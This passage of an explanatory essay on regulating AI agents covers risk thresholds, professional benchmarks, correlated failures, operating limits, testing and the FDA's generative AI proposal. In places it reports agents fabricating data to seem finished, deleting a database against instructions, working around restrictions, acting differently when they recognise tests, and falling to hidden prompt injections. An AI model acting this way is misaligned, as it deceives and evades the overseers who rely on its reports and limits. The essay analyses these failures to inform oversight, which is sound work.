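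| | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) |
| AI can coach novices in the laboratory and help plan an attack, with no new safeguards | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Counting tasks doesn't help here, because an agent could answer a billion questions harmlessly and contribute to a catastrophe with the next answer. The harm has no useful upper limit either, since Righetti's range for a successful attack is 100,000 to 10 million deaths. Nobody has agreed to tolerate the baseline of 0.15%, and it is hard to test against history, because even 50 years without such an attack would show only that the yearly chance was probably below 6%. Failures would not be independent, because one person who found a way around a model's safeguards could tell others. The model in use would then be more dangerous than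 the one the company had tested.

The failure rate for a single request also understates the risk from an attacker, who can keep trying. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of dangerous requests. Someone who makes one such request by accident has a 1% chance of getting past it, but a determined user who tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

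In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that risk assessment methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists can research their options before choosing one. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* similarly found that diagrams assigning a probability to each step of an attack were not enough by themselves.

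### The case for numbers

Supporters of numerical targets reply that a rough estimate is better than none. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step way to produce one:

1. Choose representative scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking a small company.
2. Break each into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each tries, the chance of success and the damage.
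3. Estimate each factor without AI.
4. Choose evidence of what AI can do, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each factor.
6. Combine the estimates in thousands of simulations, which give a range of possible damage.

Multiplying the factors can reveal a danger that separate capability tests miss. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, which might seem modest for any one, expected damage would rise about fivefold. Numerical predictions also make mistakes easier to find. If a company predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals barely move, the company knows its model is wrong.

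Reliability engineers also argue that graver harms must be much rarer. By the MIRI essay's very rough estimate, well-run American oil companies routinely accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source of risk. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but everyone on board knows the danger. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave if the chance of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million.

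HSE's limit for a major industrial site is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people. Scaled in proportion to Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths, this gives a rough limit for an epidemic of 1 in 250 million per year. Righetti's estimate of the increase due to AI, 0.85 percentage points a year, is about two million times higher. Even if that estimate were 1,000 times too high, the increase would still be far above the limit. A very uncertain estimate can therefore be enough to show that a model needs strong safeguards.

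It cannot show that the safeguards are strong enough, because no amount of experience could confirm a rate of 1 in 250 million a year. Compton's colleagues could calculate the danger because they understood the physics, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how their models behave. The MIRI essay concludes that nobody should build superintelligent AI until people know how to do so safely. Its comparison with other industries does not settle whether that is right, because it leaves out AI's benefits, as the essay concedes.

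### The case against

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, AI companies and officials discussed risk thresholds with representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account includes a warning to "beware the analogy" with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. AI systems keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and a general-purpose system could cause many kinds of harm. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Their objection addresses AI's novelty, but a reactor still differs from a general-purpose AI system because it has one main purpose and its operator knows where it is.

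Participants also warned that a number can hide value judgements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continued. The examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in losses, so anyone who uses the 10% figure accepts, perhaps without noticing, that these two outcomes belong in the same category.

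Numerical scores can also give a false sense of precision, a drawback listed in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). If each of Murray and colleagues' four factors is half its true value, the result is one-sixteenth of its true value. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and advised against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

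Expert estimates have already done badly in one test. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 experts and skilled forecasters to predict the results:

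| Novices who completed all three tasks | Median prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| With AI as well | 27% | 5.2% |

Virologists predicted the results less accurately than forecasters with no special knowledge of viruses. After respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved closer together. The trial provides little evidence about today's more capable models, but it shows that experiments can correct such estimates. Companies might still be tempted to produce low estimates, so Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps of an attack.

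Experts may agree more about how much AI multiplies a risk than about the risk itself. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. This is a fivefold increase, compared with nearly sevenfold in Righetti's model. A regulator could limit how much AI multiplies the risk, but only if the baseline stays fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some companies measure a new model's risk against that of existing models and other technologies. That could let the risk grow with each release, as it can when the FDA compares each new device with a recent one.

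### The careful and competent professional

A human benchmark avoids some of the problems with numerical targets, because a regulator doesn't have to choose a number before asking whether an agent works as a careful and competent professional would. But such a benchmark is easier to set for driving, which is a single job with a single test, than for an agent that might issue a refund, summarise a contract and give advice about a rash within the same hour.

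Regulators could judge each task by the standard of the profession that normally does it, such as a bookkeeper's for a refund or a doctor's for advice about a rash, but companies would then have a reason to describe medical advice as general information to avoid the doctor's standard. Some users would otherwise have asked nobody about the rash, so they might be worse off if the agent refused to answer unless it could match a doctor.

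*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents directly with professionals. It gave agents a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, among colleagues played by an AI model. The tasks were technically easy, but the agent had to know what it had no authority to decide, promise or share. The best agent, Astra 6.2, completed 84% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50% in all three. In one task it played a television programming director, and in two of three attempts it offered an advertiser airtime without the required approval.

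The researchers also had professionals do the same work, and compared them with the agents on 27 of the 100 tasks:

| What the job required | Share of checks agents passed, all tasks | Average agent's lead over professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 92.8% | 26 percentage points |
| Working with others, apart from discretion | 76.3% | 21 points |
| Discretion and fairness | 61.3% | 1 point, which could be chance |

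The professionals were at a disadvantage because the company was new to them and the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time. The agents' scores may also look worse than they would in ordinary work, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four AI models had failed.

On average, the agents did better than the people, but even the three strongest failed 31% of the checks on keeping confidences. An employer would not excuse an accountant for revealing secrets just because the accounts were excellent, so a professional standard should apply to each duty separately. More capable models won't necessarily solve this problem. Barres and colleagues found that extra reasoning cut failures to act by 30% but failures to hold back by only 10%.

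Agents can also fail in ways that a careful person would not. A careful clerk who could not read a bill would say so, but *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes agents that struggled to read figures from images of bills and that made up data to appear to have finished a task.

### When each action is as safe as a person's

Suppose a careful clerk edits 50 records a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, or one error every 20 working days. An agent with the same error rate that edits 50,000 records a day makes 50 errors a day. If it replaces 1,000 clerks, the total number of errors stays the same. But if the company makes ten times as many edits because each one costs less, the agent would need an error rate of one in 10,000 to keep the total from rising.

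Speed matters even if the total number of tasks stays the same. If a supervisor takes a day to discover a misunderstood rule, someone has to check 50 records if the clerk did the work, or 50,000 if the agent did.

Human review can catch errors before they take effect, but it slows the agent down. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but it is unacceptable if nobody does. Matching a professional's error rate is therefore not enough if the professional was supervised and the agent is not.

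### When identical copies fail together

Professionals mostly make their mistakes separately. Suppose 10,000 companies each use an agent to pay their staff, and each agent fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about ten companies miss a payment on a typical day, and their banks can probably help. If the agents are identical copies that always fail together, the average failure rate is the same, but on one day in 1,000 none of the companies can pay their staff.

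Shared failures also make test results misleading. The identical agents, which each fail on average once in 1,000 days, have a 69% chance of getting through a whole year without a failure. Someone who treated that year as 3.65 million independent days of evidence would wrongly conclude from the rule of three that each agent fails less than once in 1.2 million days.

Real models' errors are not perfectly correlated, but the correlation can be high. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents that used the same model. Ten such agents are equivalent to only 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters.

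Models from different companies tend to make similar errors, so using several of them helps less than one might expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem outside forecasting. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave instead of assuming that different developers or designs make them independent.

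This weakens the case for having one agent check another. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 tasks and an independent checker misses one error in 100, only one task in 100,000 ends with an undetected error. But when Barres and colleagues asked five models whether agents had handled a workday well, without giving the models the list of requirements, four of the five objected to only 22–38% of the failed days. A checker that caught 30% of errors would reduce the rate of undetected errors only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,430. In 39% of the lapses that the models let through, they described the forbidden act and approved of it. Voting has a similar weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among programs from five models achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs' errors had been independent.

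A benchmark based on human professionals doesn't cover simultaneous failures, because no bookkeeper's mistake can stop 10,000 payrolls at once. HSE's separate limit on mass accidents is a better precedent. A regulator could hold each agent to the professional standard and also set a much stricter limit on faults that would affect thousands of companies on the same day. The developer would have to show that it meets that limit with evidence about what the copies share, such as their model, instructions and suppliers, because the copies' combined days without an incident would prove very little.

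## Whether operating limits, tests and staged approval suit AI agents

Even if a regulator cannot reliably quantify an agent's risk or compare the agent fairly with a professional, it can restrict what the agent may do, test it within those restrictions and allow its release in stages. Self-driving car regulators do all three. These methods carry over well to agents with a few narrow tools, but badly to agents that can do anything a person can do at a computer.

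### An operating domain for a travel agent

For a software agent, the equivalents of the roads, speeds and weather in a car's operational design domain are the tools it may use, the data it may read, the accounts it may act through, the money it may spend and the parts of the internet it may reach. The domain should also state whether the agent may take actions it cannot undo, and when a person must approve. An invented agent that books business trips might have this one:

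| Condition | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search for, hold, book and cancel flights, trains and hotels | The agent has no other tools |
| Data | The traveller's calendar and passport details, but not email | Access permissions |
| Accounts | The employer's travel account | A separate login for the agent |
| Spending | $600 a booking and $2,000 a trip | A payment card issued for that trip |
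| Network | Twelve approved booking services | A firewall |
| Reversibility | Only bookings it can cancel free of charge, unless the traveller approves | The booking software, which checks the fare rules |
| Approval | Needed for non-refundable tickets and bookings over $600 | The booking software, which waits for a reply |

The limit per trip matters as much as the limit per booking. With only a limit per booking, an agent stuck in a loop could make 30 bookings of $500 each and spend $15,000 without breaking a rule.

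Simply stopping at the boundary can do harm. Suppose a storm cancels a flight at 10 p.m. and the traveller asks the agent to rearrange her trip, but then her phone battery dies. The agent cancels her old hotel and finds that the cheapest room near the airport costs $650. If it stops there, she has nowhere to sleep. A better procedure would be:

1. Secure the new booking before cancelling the old one.
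2. If the new booking is over the limit, place a free hold on it and leave everything else as it is.
3. Ask the traveller, and then a staffed travel desk, giving the price and the time when the hold expires.
4. If nobody answers by then, use a fallback that the employer approved in advance, such as one refundable hotel night for up to $800.

Stopping is reasonably safe for a car on most roads, so one definition of a minimal risk condition works for nearly every journey. An AI agent needs a different definition for each task, and some half-finished tasks have no safe state to stop in. For example, an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database may do less damage by finishing than by stopping.

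### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Roads and physics limit what a car can encounter, but a general-purpose agent can receive any task that someone can put into words. A single sentence can take it from travel into medicine. A traveller who asks whether she can fly when 35 weeks pregnant may want the airline's rule, a doctor's opinion or both. A company that banned medical questions would also stop the agent from telling her the airline's rule.

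Limits on an AI agent's actions are easier to state and check than limits on the subjects it deals with. They can even be more exact than a car's operating limits, because a car's software has to estimate from camera images whether fog is getting thicker, while a payment system has the exact price of a ticket.

A limit's reliability also depends on whether it is an instruction to the model or a restriction in the software around it. Suppose an agent obeys the instruction "never spend more than $600" 99.9% of the time. Over 50,000 cases where the instruction applies, it will overspend 50 times, whereas a card with a $600 limit would block the overspending every time. The Replit assistant that deleted a production database had instructions not to do so. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use,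 usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Enforcement covers only what the enforcing software can detect. The card works the same way whether the hotel is in Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine, and the firewall won't block a fraudulent hotel that collects passport numbers if an approved booking service lists it. General tools weaken enforcement further, because an agent with a web browser and a traveller's saved passwords can do almost anything the traveller can do online. A list of the agent's permitted tools therefore gives very little information about its domain, and a company will struggle to give a fully general agent a well-defined one.

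The FDA seems to have accepted a narrow design of this kind. In December 2025 it cleared software from UpDoc, a company that uses AI to follow up with patients between visits. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, describes the software as conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. The language model presumably cannot change the protocol, though it might phrase a question badly. A government spokesperson nevertheless told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. The agency may not count a device as generative AI if its generative part only handles the conversation.

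### Levels of autonomy for agents

Rules for agents could also depend on how autonomous they are, but the published scales measure different things. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) ranks agents by the range of tasks they automate, from a single task to every task without oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars, and from level 3 upwards the agent itself decides when to hand control back to a person. The same travel agent would rank differently on each:

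| Scale | The travel agent's level |
|---|---|
| *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* | 2 of 5, because it performs a range of automated tasks |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | 4 of 5, because the traveller mainly approves |
| *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* | 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 if it can tell when to ask for help, otherwise 2 |

A law requiring constant supervision "from level 3" would therefore cover this agent on one scale, exempt it on another and leave its status on the third open to argument.

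An AI agent's capability is separate from its autonomy. A highly capable model that can only draft emails has less autonomy than a less capable one with a company credit card. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of capability that inform how much autonomy an organisation allows but do not determine it. Yet most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. A regulator that used such a benchmark would put strict rules on the model that drafts emails and might overlook the one with the credit card.

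The ability to hand back control is the most useful of these measures for operating limits, because some boundaries are too vague for software to enforce, so the agent has to notice them itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents in its study at level 2 on the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*. The agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. Agents like these need restrictions that do not depend on their judgement.

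*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from its own scale, on which people give up more control at each level and risk rises. That is a good reason for caution, but the level of autonomy is a poor measure of danger, as it is with surgical robots. An agent that reorders printer paper without asking anyone is more autonomous than one that recommends an insulin dose, but much less dangerous.

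### Scenario tests for agents

Much of the method for testing cars also works for agents. Testers could start with a functional scenario, such as a cancelled flight whose replacement costs too much. They could then set ranges for the price ($300 to $1,500) and the traveller's reply time (zero to two hours). If the spending limit were $600, they could test the agent on either side of it, at $599 and $601.

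The wording of a request has no such range. Two requests with no words in common can mean the same thing, and changing one word can reverse a request's meaning. The FDA similarly wrote of medical AI that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). As with traffic, testers can still count the one-off requests in their logs to estimate how often new kinds will appear.

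An agent may also respond differently to identical requests. One that handles a scenario correctly 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row. By the rule of three, testers need 300 runs without a failure to show that an agent fails a scenario less than 1% of the time. Testing 500 scenarios this way takes 150,000 runs. That many runs would be impractical with cars, but at ten cents each they would cost $15,000, and the company could repeat them whenever the model changed.

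The company first has to know that the model has changed. Many agents run on another company's model, which its developer may update without the agent's maker doing anything. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes, according to Arnold & Porter. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of updates would help. So would rerunning a small set of tests every night, although it would miss rare failures.

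A harder problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the first as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models spotted tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse at this.

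Some evidence suggests that models can behave differently when they recognise a test, though recognition alone does not prove that they do. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model's output included suspicions of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

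An agent that recognises only some tests can still badly distort the results. Suppose it breaks its limits in 5% of real jobs and unrecognised tests, but in only 0.5% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a failure rate of 1.4%, and the true rate will be about 3.6 times that.

Car regulators have faced a deliberate version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring cars in ordinary driving. The equivalent of road testing for an agent is shadow deployment, in which it receives real requests but nobody acts on its answers. This removes the artificial details that give a test away. It works best for single decisions. If the agent would have booked a noon flight but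 the human clerk booked one at three, later events follow from the clerk's choice, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have handled the consequences of its own decision.

### The FDA's proposal for generative AI

The fullest attempt so far to adapt an existing safety regime to such systems is a discussion paper that the FDA published on 18 August 2026. The 30-page paper contains 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the FDA's page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper changes no policy and does not settle whether the agency would need new legal powers.

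The paper rates each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, in four steps: giving neutral information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. The other is how severe the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples:

| | Less severe consequences | More severe consequences |
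|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The second axis covers what the autonomy scales leave out. The FDA would also judge advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. It would test whole conversations, because a chatbot can begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. It would count unnecessary trips to hospital as a harm, so a manufacturer could not pass the test with a device that sends everyone to the emergency room.

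The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating devices, modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The first stage, equivalent to an exam, would test up to ten elements covering safety, clinical skill, reliability across different patients and wordings, and, for agents, planning and tool use. One element checks whether an agent stops for human approval before an irreversible action. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, using old patient records, shadow deployment, trained actors, clinicians' review of real cases or a full clinical study. Riskier devices would need stronger evidence.

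The comparison with doctors has the same weakness as the comparison with learner drivers, because a model may solve a dosing problem but fail when someone rewords it. The FDA's proposed tests partly address this by using paraphrased questions and repeated runs.

The FDA suggests comparing a device with either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". This is similar to choosing between a careful driver and an average driver as the standard for self-driving cars. If the median clinician misses 4% of heart attacks and a panel misses 1%, a device that misses 3% would meet the median-clinician standard but not the panel standard.

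FDA Law Blog objects that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should derive their pass marks, a question that arguably comes before any discussion of risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that it is unclear what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. The proposal therefore covers how to measure risk much more fully than how much risk to accept.

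#### Confidential files on foundation models

The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it, so a manufacturer would have to answer for a model it may be unable to inspect. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about a model's design, training data, known medical failures and planned updates, and that manufacturers could refer to the file with permission. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such a file would not authorise the model for any use. The manufacturer would still have to prove its own device safe. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A developer whose model already sells well gains little from revealing its weaknesses, unless manufacturers start choosing models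 that have a file.

#### Less certainty before approval, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at approval in return for stronger monitoring. Whether this is a good trade depends largely on how many patients use the device before anyone finds a fault. Suppose the FDA would tolerate one dangerous answer per 1,000 patients, and a manufacturer has tested 300 cases without finding one. The true rate could still be 1%. If 100,000 patients used the device in its first month, that rate would mean 1,000 dangerous answers, when the FDA would tolerate only 100.

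If clinicians reviewed a random 500 of those answers and the true rate was 1%, they would have about an 88% chance of finding at least three dangerous ones. At the tolerated rate, the chance would be only about 1%. The review would probably expose the fault within a month. If the FDA had also limited the launch to 5,000 patients, there would have been 50 dangerous answers instead of 1,000. A small launch makes the trade much easier to defend, but only for errors that a reviewer can recognise quickly. Monthly reviews would not have helped with robotic mastectomy, where the harm that matters most takes years to appear.

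The FDA would have to be able to enforce the monitoring, and enforcement may require new legal authority, according to FDA Law Blog. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the emphasis on monitoring but told MedTech Dive that vendors do not always keep their products working well after sale. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer, expected the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates. Innolitics argues that monitoring finds failures no earlier study could predict and saves manufacturers money, though the company sells them this kind of work.

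#### Responses to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The most detailed business response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise place similar devices differently. It also warns that sudden jumps in requirements would lead companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing risk. The Swiss drone association made a similar complaint about EASA's size classes.

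The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would also replace "competency" with tests of specific tasks, since the general term could suggest that a device has humanlike abilities. This seems right for a device with one job, but task tests are harder to apply to an assistant that answers any medical question, because nobody can list its tasks in advance. That is why the FDA turned to general competence.

Hospitals and doctors are more concerned about who is responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Their case is strong when a clinician cannot check the output and weaker when a hospital uses a tool for patients it was never meant for.

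### Safety cases for AI models

Since nobody can list all of a general model's tasks, some developers and researchers have turned to safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make. Each has a different weak point:

| Argument | Claim | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm | Testers may have missed some of its abilities, and the next model may have more |
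| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm | Attackers can keep trying until they find a gap |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but would not | It may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Deference | Trusted AI advisers judge the model safe | The advisers may share its errors |

The inability argument is the easiest to test. In 2024 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could help attackers, chooses test tasks to represent them and shows that the model fails those tasks. But the argument stops working as models improve. After two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company could no longer credibly argue that they were unable to attack a real network. Developers of the strongest models therefore have to rely more on control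 and trustworthiness, where the evidence is weaker.

Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) made a broader argument about whether Claude Opus 4 might undermine the organisations that use it, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report and broadly agreed with the conclusion, though not with every step of the argument. This outside review makes the report more credible than Anthropic's assessment alone would be. But Anthropic published the report about five months after releasing the model, too late to inform the release decision. The argument also relied partly on the model's behaviour in tests, which is less reliable evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

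### Releasing agents in stages

AI companies have released some products gradually for years. In 2019 OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, with a larger version each time, while researchers looked for misuse. The company could have stopped between steps but could not have withdrawn a version that people had already downloaded. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can switch it off even after release.

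The launch of Anthropic's browser agent more closely resembles that of a robotaxi. In August 2025 the company gave the agent to 1,000 subscribers, blocked it from some kinds of website, such as financial services, and had it ask before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. In Anthropic's tests, malicious instructions hidden in places such as web pages and emails succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. At the lower rate, there is a 70% chance that at least one of ten independent attacks would succeed. The small launch limited how many people were exposed while the company worked on the problem, but it did not make the agent safe.

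A small launch reveals little about rare failures. If 1,000 users each give an agent 20 tasks a day for a month without a serious incident, then by the rule of three the rate is probably below one in 200,000 tasks. At the same usage, 10 million users could still have up to 1,000 serious incidents a day. The first users may also be unusually careful. Staged release is better at revealing accidents than attacks, because criminals have little reason to attack a product that hardly anyone uses.

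California decides when a robotaxi company may move to the next stage, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves, apart from cases such as GPT-5.6, whose first release OpenAI limited at the US government's request. The American Medical Association wants AI agents in medicine to earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. For the travel agent, an employer or regulator could set the conditions in advance:

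| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest trips for a person to book | 3,000 suggestions without a serious error |
| 2 | Book refundable trips within its spending limits | 30,000 bookings without a serious error, including some that attackers tried to disrupt |
| 3 | Buy non-refundable tickets without asking | Continued checks of a random sample |

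Each stage allows errors that could not occur in the one before. An agent that only makes suggestions, for example, cannot pay the wrong hotel. A low error rate at one stage should therefore not count as proof that the agent will do well at the next. If the agent does badly, the employer can move it back a stage, as California did with Cruise, but only if the employer still has staff who know how to book the trips.
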